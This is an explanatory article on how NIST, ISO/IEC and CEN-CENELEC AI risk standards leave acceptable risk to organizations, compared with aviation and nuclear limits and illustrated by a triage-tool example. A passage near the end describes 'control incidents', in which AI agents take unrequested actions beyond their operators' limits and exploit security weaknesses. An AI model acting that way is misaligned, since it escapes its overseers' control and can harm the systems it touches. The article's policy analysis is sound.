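# How NIST, ISO and other standards bodies treat AI risk tolerance

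## What risk tolerance means and who can set it

Risk tolerance is an organization's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Under the main standards for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), an organization has to decide how much risk it will accept from the systems it builds, sells or uses, but the standards do not set an acceptable level. This matters because much of the harm an AI system can do falls on people outside the organization, who usually have no part in the decision.

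A few bodies write most of these documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that publishes measurement methods and technical guidance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards institutes, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical and electronic technology. They publish joint AI standards under the label "ISO/IEC". Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards that the European Commission requests to support EU law.

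### Frameworks, standards and laws

These documents differ in what happens to an organization that ignores them. Ignoring a voluntary framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (the AI RMF), has no direct consequence. A certifiable standard is also voluntary, but it consists of requirements that an outside auditor can check, and an organization that passes gets a certificate to show its customers. ISO/IEC 42001 is certifiable, while ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance. A certificate is evidence that a company runs a certain process, but not that its products fall below any particular level of risk.

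The European Commission requests harmonised standards. Once it has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may still prove compliance another way. The draft European standard prEN 18228 is a candidate for harmonised status. A law, such as the EU's AI Act, binds everyone within its scope whether or not a standard exists.

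### The vocabulary, on a chairlift

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. A regulator may well want separate limits for a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

Suppose a company runs a chairlift on a windy mountain. Its *risk tolerance* is how willing the owners are to run the lift in gusts, given that they lose ticket sales every day it is closed. The lift operator needs something more specific to decide whether to open on a windy morning, so the company writes *risk acceptance criteria*, the rules for deciding whether an assessed risk is acceptable. One rule might be to open only if the estimated chance of a serious injury is below one in ten million per ride.

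The one-in-ten-million figure is an *acceptable-risk level*, a specific limit above which the lift may not run. It is also a *risk threshold* because it is defined by a likelihood and a severity. The number alone doesn't show whether the company chose it or a state inspectorate imposed it.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the company has fitted safety bars, wind sensors and a backup brake. *Overall* residual risk covers all hazards together, including wind, a snapped cable and a child slipping off at the top. A *red line* is a prohibition that holds whatever the benefits or the estimated probability of harm. An example would be "No passengers while the backup brake is out of service", which would apply even if there were a long queue at the bottom station or the company calculated that the risk was low.

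Risk acceptance criteria need not contain numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats thresholds as one type among several. A risk may also count as acceptable because it is as low as reasonably practicable, because the company uses the best available technology, or because the people affected have consented. Each type reflects an ethical view that its users rarely state. According to the paper, thresholds lean towards utilitarianism because they put more weight on outcomes and general welfare than on process or individual liberty.

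Writers use "risk tolerance" to mean either an attitude or a limit, so readers have to check which is meant. NIST defines it as a "readiness to bear the risk", whereas Koessler and colleagues list "risk tolerances" as another name for risk thresholds and cite NIST for it. In NIST's definition, the organization bears the risk. This fits poorly with NIST's observation that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities", because those people bear risk that the organization chose to tolerate.

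### Two traditions

AI standards draw on two older lines of work that define "risk" differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares them. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing any risk in any organization, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. The NIST and ISO/IEC documents on AI draw mainly on ISO 31000, while the European draft draws mainly on Guide 51.

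A chairlift company's objectives are to make money and stay in business. Under ISO 31000, a skier's broken leg therefore counts through the lawsuit, week's closure or bad press it brings the company, and the extra ticket sales from staying open on a gusty day count on the other side. Deciding how much of this risk to bear looks like deciding how much debt to carry. Reasonable owners will decide differently, and it is hard to see why anyone else should decide for them.

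Under Guide 51, the risk is the broken leg. The definition doesn't include the owners' desire for revenue, and their willingness to bear the risk matters little because they aren't the ones bearing it. Benefits can be considered later, when somebody decides what level of harm is worth accepting.

Under ISO 31000, a ski company that insures itself against injury claims has carried out a legitimate "risk treatment", because the insurance reduces the effect of uncertainty on the company's objectives. But it doesn't make skiers any less likely to fall. Ziosi and colleagues therefore use the term "risk mitigation" instead, to exclude options such as transferring or accepting a risk, which do nothing to reduce harm. They keep ISO 31000 for the outline of the process and give Guide 51 priority for its content.

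ISO 31000 can also cover injuries to strangers, but only if the organization chooses to include their safety in its objectives. Defining risk as harm to people does not determine who should set the limit, though it makes the company a much less natural choice.

### A fixed level: one in a billion

Some industries do have numbers that an individual company did not choose for itself. US rules for the systems on large airplanes require that any catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", without attaching a figure to those words. The figure comes from guidance. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, the permitted probability falls as severity rises:

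| Severity of the failure condition | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Average probability per flight-hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 or less (for reference only) |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion or less |

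The last row applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the airplane as a whole. Its value is an average: the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the working lives of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. It covers only hazards that engineers can handle statistically, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on flight-crew errors. The agency says its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

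The number itself is British. By the FAA's account, the British Civil Aviation Authority worked it out in connection with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, starting in the 1960s. The authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million flight-hours and roughly estimated that failures of the airplane's systems caused a tenth of such accidents. That left one in ten million for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check the total turned out to be onerous, so the authority assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

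10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it judges that the safety airplanes have achieved in service remains acceptable. This well-known acceptable-risk level is based on an estimated accident rate, a rough fraction and a convenient round number, not on a theory of how many deaths are tolerable. Its authority comes largely from the safety record of airplanes in the decades since.

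To get an airplane approved, a manufacturer must do more than meet the probability limit. Designers must also assume that any single component will fail, "regardless of its probability", and ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. This requirement is close to a red line, although the FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as for failures so physically implausible that nobody expects them ever to happen. The circular is not legally binding. It describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulation, and a manufacturer may propose another, so its role is roughly that of a harmonised standard under EU law.

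### Two lines and a duty: nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors a handbook, *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), that classes a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. A risk between these thresholds is tolerable if certain conditions are met. For workers, the upper threshold is 1 in 1,000 a year and the lower threshold is the same as for the public.

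ONR's figures measure one person's chance of dying in a year because of activities on the site. Koessler and colleagues mistakenly give the figures for the public "per plant-year", which would describe the risk from one reactor, but a person may live next to a site with several facilities. ONR took the values from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a framework from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. That framework extended an earlier one for nuclear power stations.

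Units matter just as much when comparing industries. Suppose an airplane had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, and each would kill everyone on board. A passenger who flew 100 hours a year would then run a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from them each year, which lies between the two British lines. On those assumptions, the one-in-a-billion limit is laxer than the one-in-a-million line, though it sounds far stricter.

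A limit on each person's risk also does not account for accidents that kill hundreds of people at once, so ONR has a separate measure for them. The draft of the next edition of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets the upper line for accidents causing 100 or more deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole site, and the lower line at 1 in 10 million.

ALARP, rather than either line, determines when an operator may stop improving safety. It stands for "as low as reasonably practicable" and is the usual shorthand for a duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The operator must first meet established good practice in engineering and management. It must then look for further measures, and may turn one down only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Suppose a second backup pump costs £3 million and would avert harm that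 analysts value at £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify the pump, but under ALARP the operator can reject it only by showing that three to one is *gross* disproportion. ONR makes this harder to show the higher the risk. It also doesn't let a cost-benefit analysis form the whole case or undermine existing good practice.

An operator that has left a reasonably practicable measure undone can be breaking the law even if its plant's risk is well under 1 in 10,000. The duty to take such measures continues even below 1 in 1,000,000, where inspectors stop pressing for improvements. An old plant above the upper line may keep running for a while if nothing practicable would reduce the risk in the short term and the operator has a plan to bring it down. ONR states in the 2026 draft that its risk framework "has no legal status". Inspectors use the lines to decide where to direct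 their attention. The hard legal limits are on radiation dose, such as 1 millisievert a year for a person off the site.

ALARP appeals to a regulator who cannot defend a particular number, because the duty applies at every level of risk and becomes more demanding as safety technology gets cheaper. But somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and in Britain that judgement is now in dispute. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a taskforce had recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, to correct what the taskforce saw as an overly conservative culture. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it would convene an independent panel on how regulators and industry interpret the framework. It also intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *UK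 government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

In its July consultation on the draft, ONR (2026) planned to publish the final principles by the end of the year and to update the risk framework once it had the panel's findings. The draft keeps both public figures but renames the lower one a "regulatory focus level", so that nobody mistakes it for a target. It also raises the threshold below which inspectors would not seek improvements, from a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year to a person off the site to 0.1. Both the level and the choice of who sets it are still open to revision after decades of regulation.

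### Three questions for any standard

Does the standard require risk acceptance criteria, or only suggest that an organization consider them? Does it set the level of acceptable risk, or leave that to whoever applies it? Does it address the organization's own losses or injury to other people?

A standard can require an organization to set risk criteria without specifying how much risk is acceptable. The organization can then comply by writing down a limit, however lax, and keeping to it. A company's lax limit on its own losses mostly endangers its owners and creditors, who at least chose to deal with it. A lax limit on injuries to other people is more serious because it endangers people who may never have heard of the company.

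## Tolerance as the organization's own choice: NIST and ISO/IEC

The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". An organization should first follow any existing legal, sector or professional limits. Where there are none, NIST asks it to "define reasonable risk tolerance" and manage its risks against that, but offers no test of what is reasonable.

Organizations in regulated industries have existing rules to defer to. In the US, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regulates national banks. Its framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) covers banks' use of AI in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and includes illustrative tiers for sorting systems by risk. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has much less regulation to defer to, so it has to decide more of its risk tolerance itself.

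### Why NIST sets no level

NIST says that how much risk is acceptable depends heavily on the use. An error rate that is acceptable in software that sorts holiday photos would be intolerable in software that reads X-rays. Tolerances also shift as technology, policies and social norms change, and organizations differ in their priorities and resources. These are reasons against setting a single number for acceptable risk across all AI systems, but they are much weaker reasons against setting one for a particular use, as the FAA does for the systems on large airplanes and ONR does for nuclear sites.

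Measuring risk is the harder problem. NIST notes that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, that laboratory results may not hold in actual use, and that people can game a metric. Companies face these difficulties as much as NIST does. A developer that cannot estimate how often its model gives dangerous medical advice cannot tell whether it is within its own limit or anyone else's. NIST also warns that a risk nobody can measure may be large or small.

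NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts while the problems of specifying tolerances remain unsolved. NIST does not say whether an organization in that position should wait or go ahead. This is a problem for frontier AI because the worst harms people worry about have never happened, so there is no accident record from which to estimate a rate.

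### From a written tolerance to a go-ahead

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists numbered outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organization following it determines and documents its risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and uses that tolerance to decide how much risk management it needs (Govern 1.3). It demonstrates that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance" (Measure 2.6). It also determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1).

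Under Govern 1.3, an organization that tolerates more risk can also justify doing less to look for it. Measure 1.3 calls for consulting users, outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company's willingness to take risks helps determine how much it consults the people who would bear them.

Map 1.5 does not specify what form a tolerance should take, so a company could document its tolerance as "we have a low tolerance for safety risks", which nobody could test a system against. Manage 1.4 calls for a record of the residual risks to the organizations that acquire a system and to its end users, but not to third parties, such as a patient whose doctor uses the tool. Map 5.1 covers third parties because it calls for the likelihood and size of each impact on individuals, communities and society. An organization that follows both will know about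 the harm to third parties but will have no particular limit to compare it with.

NIST does not describe any of this as a checklist, and organizations may choose which categories to use. A company can therefore skip Map 1.5 and still truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF.

### The instruction to stop

NIST comes close to setting a limit in one passage. It says that if a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", the organization should safely halt development and deployment until it can manage the risks well enough. Examples include cases where significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

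The passage does not define "catastrophic" or attach a probability to "present", so it is unclear whether the last example overrides the company's own tolerance. A strict reader could conclude that it does, and that a company must stop if its system carries any catastrophic risk. Few powerful systems could go ahead under that reading. The FAA certifies airliners even though every one carries some risk of a catastrophic crash, because that risk is tiny. If the example instead covers only a substantial chance of catastrophe, someone still has to decide how large a chance is substantial.

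The organization itself makes this judgement. The sentence just before the clause concerns risks "which the organization determines to be highest", and under Govern 2.3 executives are responsible for decisions about risk. No outside body reviews their judgement. The clause may strengthen the position of executives or staff who already believe that a system is too dangerous, but it does little to constrain executives who sincerely disagree or who avoid the question. It also stops applying once the organization considers the risk sufficiently managed, so it is not a red line.

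The American Civil Liberties Union's *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a letter to NIST, quotes an earlier version of the clause from the August 2022 draft. That version covered "some cases" in which a system presents "the highest risk", and the pause lasted until the organization could sufficiently mitigate the risk. The final text refers to unacceptable risk instead, which is slightly broader, since a risk can be unacceptable without being among the highest. It also replaces "mitigated" with "managed", which makes the pause easier to end, at least on paper. Manage 1.3 lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk as possible responses, so a company could argue that buying insurance counted as managing the risk, as it would under ISO 31000.

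### What the ACLU asked for

The ACLU wanted NIST to give more guidance on whether to build a system at all. It thought the draft treated abandoning a system as drastic, when it is often routine. In its example, a government agency considers an AI tool for catching fraudulent benefit claims. The tool could cost millions to build, millions more to audit, and still more in payments to people who had wrongly lost their benefits. Doing without the tool could be cheaper even if the agency paid more in benefits.

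It proposed that organizations publish in advance the conditions under which they would cancel a project, and that they consider "bright lines that they refuse to cross regardless of the regulatory environment". It also asked NIST to include case studies that end with someone abandoning the system, and objected that it was unclear how to decide which risks were "highest".

The final text includes some provisions for rejecting or retiring an AI system. The map function leads to an initial go/no-go decision on whether to design, develop or deploy a system, although the ACLU had already found go/no-go language in the draft. Manage 2.1 asks organizations to consider viable non-AI alternatives, and Govern 1.7 covers safe decommissioning. But NIST does not ask anyone to publish stopping conditions or bright lines, or give a method for deciding whether a risk is unacceptable.

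Most of these requests would still have let the organization set its own limit. Publication would have had some value, because it would have made it easier to embarrass a company that broke its own rules. The ACLU also called it "unrealistic" to expect profit-seeking companies to decide, under a voluntary framework, whether to give up a tool they have already invested in. Better wording cannot resolve that objection. In the ACLU's view, the incentives will keep favoring profit unless a regulator or a binding agreement with a third party ensures compliance.

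### ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001

Two standards that ISO and IEC published in 2023 also leave the choice of risk tolerance to the organization. ISO/IEC 23894 follows the process in ISO 31000 and adds AI-specific guidance, with annexes on objectives, sources of risk and the AI system life cycle. It recommends that an organization define criteria for judging its risks in light of its own objectives.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to run its AI work. The organization must establish criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, a step that users of the AI RMF can skip. It then identifies its risks, estimates their likelihood and their effects on the organization, individuals and society, and compares the results with its criteria.

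The organization then chooses treatment measures for each risk that needs them and checks its choices against an annex of 38 reference controls. It must justify in writing which controls it uses and which it leaves out. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a separate assessment of how the system, including its foreseeable misuse, could affect individuals, groups and societies. The organization has to document the results and consider them in its risk assessment, so it must consider harm to others as well as its own losses. But the standard sets no rule for what the organization must do if the results are bad. If the assessment shows that a product will injure ten people a year, managers have to consider those injuries but may still accept the risk.

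Certification normally runs in three-year cycles, with smaller audits in between. An auditor checks that the criteria exist, that the company applies them consistently and that the right managers signed off. Whether a company passes should depend on whether it follows its own criteria, not on how strict they are. The certificate covers only the scope the company chose, which may be a single product line. It has some value after an accident, because the company should have a record of which risk it accepted, by what criteria and on whose authority.

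### One triage tool, two decisions

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to sort arriving patients by urgency. The tool handles 100,000 patients a year and misses one emergency per 10,000 patients, or 10 a year. Two developers have built identical versions of it. One tolerates 20 misses a year at a hospital of this size, and the other tolerates 5.

| Step | Developer that tolerates 20 | Developer that tolerates 5 |
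|---|---|---|
| Write down the limit (Map 1.5; risk criteria in ISO/IEC 42001) | 1 miss in 5,000 uses | 1 miss in 20,000 uses |
| Compare the tool with it (Measure 2.6; risk assessment) | 10 misses, within the limit | 10 misses, over the limit |
| Decide (Manage 1.1; management's approval of residual risk) | Release | Improve the tool or drop it |

Both developers have followed the documents, and both could hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. A hospital that saw only the certificates would not learn that one developer had rejected a tool identical to the one the other was selling. If a medical regulator had set a limit, the AI RMF would direct both developers to follow it.

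The instruction to stop does not clearly settle the matter either. Read literally, it means the first developer should withdraw the tool after a single missed heart attack, since that is a severe harm that is "actually occurring". But the same reading would rule out a great deal of medicine that saves more people than it harms.

The stricter developer isn't necessarily making the safer choice either. If nurses working without the tool would miss 30 emergencies a year, keeping it off the market means 20 more missed emergencies, but if they would miss only 4, releasing it means 6 more. Neither company's limit accounts for how many the nurses would miss. NIST lists this need for a human baseline among the difficulties of measuring AI risk, and it is a good reason to distrust a tolerance stated only as a number.

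The developers may not know the true miss rate, either. A tool that misses one emergency in 10,000 uses has about a 37% chance of completing a trial of 10,000 patients without a miss. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 20,000, the stricter developer would need about 60,000 uses with no misses. If it ran only the shorter trial and saw no misses, it could release the same tool, sincerely believing that it had met the tighter limit.

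### The revision and the 2026 documents

NIST is revising the AI RMF, but the edits the White House requested would not change the passage on risk tolerance. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and the passage mentions none of these. In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work, and no public draft appears to exist as of early December 2026.

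A profile, which adapts the framework to a sector or technology, could instead provide a more specific tolerance. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and a concept note, from 7 April 2026, for a profile on critical infrastructure. The critical infrastructure profile is meant to guide operators towards specific practices "to consider". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) page still listed it as a concept note when last updated on 30 September 2026.

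Other recent drafts also start from the organization's own aims. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), an announcement from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes an August draft that helps organizations design AI evaluations around their own objectives. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduced a draft on technology risk, including AI risk, under which organizations describe risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms". Executives can then compare AI risks with the other risks they manage. An injury to someone outside the organization would count in those terms mainly as harm to the organization, much as under ISO 31000.

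*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, deals with frontier AI more directly. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The practices address control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. They range from technical controls to public reporting, but none caps how frequent or severe such incidents may be. Developers write their own "indicators, criteria, and severity scoring", and the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work.

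Some of the advice resembles engineering safety rules. Developers should design their security expecting agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses, much as the FAA has designers assume that any single component will fail. They should also use AI systems to attack-test their controls only where actions outside the agreed scope "could not result in harm to critical systems". That condition does not allow even a low probability of harm, so it is close to a red line, though a voluntary and very narrow one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, mentions future work on evidence, information sharing and the division of responsibilities, but does not mention a tolerable rate of incidents.

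The other frontier document is NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from using AI, for instance in making a biological weapon. Better ways to evaluate uplift would ease the measurement problem that NIST described in 2023, but a developer with a reliable figure would still need a limit to compare it with.

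### Credit under state law

Some US states have attached legal consequences to these voluntary documents. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives a company a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably count, though the act does not name it. Because the act refers to the latest version, NIST can change the requirements for the defense by revising the profile.

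Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone deploying AI that controls critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk management policy that considers the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework. The deployer has to consult the documents, but doing so gives it no legal defense. In both states, a company with a lax risk tolerance can satisfy the provision as easily as one with a strict tolerance, because the documents do not distinguish between the two.

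Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave a defense to companies that complied with either the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 and that found and fixed their own violations. In 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the act to 30 June 2026. The 2024 text may therefore not match Colorado law in December 2026.

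## Acceptable risk to other people: the European standards

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Article 5 prohibits some uses of AI. Article 9 lets providers sell high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, if the residual risk is acceptable. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

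Some of the prohibitions apply regardless of benefit. For example, nobody may use AI to build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, however useful the database would be. Others depend on harm or benefit. The ban on manipulative AI covers only manipulation that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Police may not normally use live facial recognition in public places, but they may use it to find a kidnapped child or stop an imminent terrorist attack. Elected lawmakers wrote and published the exceptions in Article 5, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains as a balance between harm to fundamental rights and important public interests.

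Article 9 requires a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The Act does not specify who makes that judgement or what level of risk is acceptable. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, calls the Act's requirements for high-risk systems deliberately open-ended and notes that they leave the provider to judge the level of risk.

Article 9 also limits the provider's freedom by requiring it to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Read literally, this is stricter than Britain's ALARP duty, because it has no exception for measures that cost far more than they are worth. General-purpose models come under separate duties and a code of practice.

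### Why the ISO/IEC standards were not enough

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for new standards to support the Act, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing them. ISO/IEC 23894 already covered AI risk management, but it starts from an organization's objectives, while the Act protects people whose interests may conflict with those objectives. A company can also meet ISO/IEC 42001 while accepting a risk to other people that the Act would not allow. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final law, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

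JTC 21's draft quality-management standard, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), adapts clauses on leadership and objectives from ISO/IEC 42001 but notes that the criteria differ because the purpose is regulatory. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the Act rather than customer satisfaction.

The AI standards are the only ones under the EU's common system for product rules that have to cover fundamental rights, according to an analysis by the Commission's research centre cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The bodies that assess products have long dealt with risks such as electric shock, but have much less experience with discrimination.

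### The draft, step by step

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May version of JTC 21's draft standard prEN 18228, treats risk as the probability and severity of harm, as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does. It is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The draft's scope section requires providers to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

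The free sample contains the introduction, the scope, a contents list and some of the definitions. Standards bodies sell the rest, and the price of the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), starts at €173.40. Anyone can therefore see the order of the steps for free, but most of the requirements for each step are only in the paid text.

The first heading covers top management, which needs a policy for setting the criteria. A provider of medical software might decide, for example, that the criteria for any new tool must require the tool to do at least as well as the staff it assists.

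The provider then needs to set criteria for each residual risk and separate criteria for the overall residual risk. Suppose the hospital triage tool's 10 missed emergencies a year consist of 4 heart attacks, 3 strokes and 3 cases of sepsis. The tool would meet a limit of 5 a year for each condition but exceed a limit of 5 a year overall.

An annex covers objective evidence for the criteria. The draft defines this as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", which might come from a measurement or a test. Data can show how many emergencies the tool misses and how many the nurses would miss without it, but data can't show that 10 is an acceptable number. "Objective criteria" can mean at most that the criteria are clear, testable and based on good evidence about the facts.

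The provider then identifies hazards, estimates the risks, compares them with the criteria and tests the system. Unlike NIST's framework, the Act requires the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing against them, so a statement such as "We have a low tolerance for safety risks" would not be enough.

The draft then sets out a hierarchy of risk controls. Only the heading is public, but under Article 9 providers first design the risk out where feasible, then add protective measures against what is left, then inform and train users. The triage developer would first look for a design that always sends patients with chest pain to a nurse. It might then add an alert for uncertain cases, and only then rely on a warning in the manual.

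Finally, the provider evaluates each remaining risk, checks that its controls are complete, evaluates the overall residual risk and reviews the whole process. The provider keeps collecting information after the product is on sale. The introduction makes the provider responsible for evaluating acceptability, taking into account "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The draft defines this as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research and may be poor if the whole industry is careless.

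### A sentence from medical devices

The wording about acceptable risk levels almost certainly comes from ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices. The scope of that standard, *Medical devices* (2019), contains the same sentence with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". The European draft also takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971 and puts most of its main steps in the same order.

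Device makers commonly turn the requirement into a grid of severity against probability and mark which combinations they will accept. A maker of infusion pumps might accept minor skin irritation in 1 in 1,000 uses but a fatal overdose only in fewer than 1 in 10 million. For all but the lowest-risk devices, EU law normally requires a review by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. The assessor can question the grid and check the device against similar products and the clinical evidence. The law also requires the remaining risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients.

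Except for some biometric systems, providers of stand-alone high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance before sale, with no such outside review. They therefore have considerably more freedom under the same sentence than device makers do.

The two standards may also differ on benefits. ISO 14971 has a clause on benefit-risk analysis, which applies when a risk fails the criteria and reducing it further isn't practicable. Article 9 doesn't mention benefits, and neither does any heading in the European draft, though the draft's full text may let providers consider them. If it doesn't, and a triage tool missed 10 emergencies where nurses would miss 30, the improvement wouldn't count in the tool's favor unless its developer had built that comparison into the criteria.

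### What would change for the triage tool

The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Under the draft, one developer could presumably still choose a limit of 20 misses a year and the other a limit of 5, but the limit of 20 would be harder to justify. Its developer would need a policy and evidence to support it, and would struggle to present it as good practice if rival tools missed only 5.

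The developer also couldn't stop improving the tool just because 10 misses is below the limit of 20. If a feasible redesign would reduce the misses to 7, Article 9 requires the redesign. This duty comes from the Act, so it applies whether or not the developer uses the standard, and it may matter more than the limit.

### Can a benefit justify interference with a right?

A lower probability of injury is better for everyone exposed to it, so it makes sense to compare probabilities and accept a small one for a large benefit. But interference with a right is often certain. Software that reads employees' messages interferes with their privacy every time it works as intended, so assessors have only the severity to judge.

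The quality-management draft quotes an earlier version of prEN 18228, in which harm includes "interference with the fundamental rights" of a person or group, and severity need not be a number. For rights, severity depends on the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. These factors are sensible, but the definition gives no method for combining them, so it doesn't help a provider compare one wrongful arrest with a thousand unfair rejections by hiring software.

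EU law allows some trade-offs between fundamental rights and other interests. Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be necessary and proportionate to a public interest or to the protection of other people's rights. This test differs from a cost-benefit analysis because even a large benefit cannot justify a measure if a less intrusive one would achieve the same end. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, cannot be limited.

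Suppose the triage tool cuts missed emergencies from 30 to 10 a year overall, but raises them from 2 to 5 among patients who don't speak the local language. Counting injuries favors the tool, because it prevents 20 misses a year. A discrimination lawyer would ask why those patients do worse and whether translated questions would solve the problem. If they would, the overall improvement does not justify leaving out the translations. But keeping the tool off the market while the developer adds them would mean more missed emergencies, at a rate of 20 a year.

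Annex C of the draft deals with rights. The contents list in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) includes headings on who has a legal duty to respect them and how to assess the extent of an interference. Who has the duty is an awkward question because the Charter mainly binds public authorities. A company that sells software to the police would be setting criteria for interference that the police commit and have to justify. The annex is only informative, so a provider can follow the standard without following the annex.

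Risks of injury and risks to rights probably need different treatment. A provider could require every system to pass the legal test, and apply its risk criteria only to the risks that remain. That would stop a favorable average from hiding an unlawful result, though someone would still have to decide what is proportionate.

### Private committees and public questions

A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute expresses doubt that standards bodies, or the large technology companies whose practices shape the state of the art, have the human rights expertise or political legitimacy to decide when a risk to rights is acceptable. It addresses the Commission's original proposal, which would have required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible" in light of the state of the art. A company that matched the state of the art could then claim that it had done everything possible.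 The summary argues for a test of reasonableness, with input from affected groups, because such a test makes the trade-offs visible.

JTC 21's draft leaves the level of acceptable risk open, so the provider has to choose one before a product goes on sale. A provider may know even less about human rights than the committee does, and it has a financial interest in the choice. It doesn't have to publish its criteria. The quality-management draft says only that providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, and in a standard "should" marks a recommendation.

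A better defence is that lawmakers themselves left the level of acceptable risk open and kept some public control. A national authority can order a provider to correct or withdraw a high-risk system that endangers people, even if the system complies with the Act, though the order may come only after the system has harmed someone. If the standards bodies fail to deliver suitable standards, the Commission can write common specifications instead, but these would set a level of acceptable risk only if the Commission were willing to choose one.

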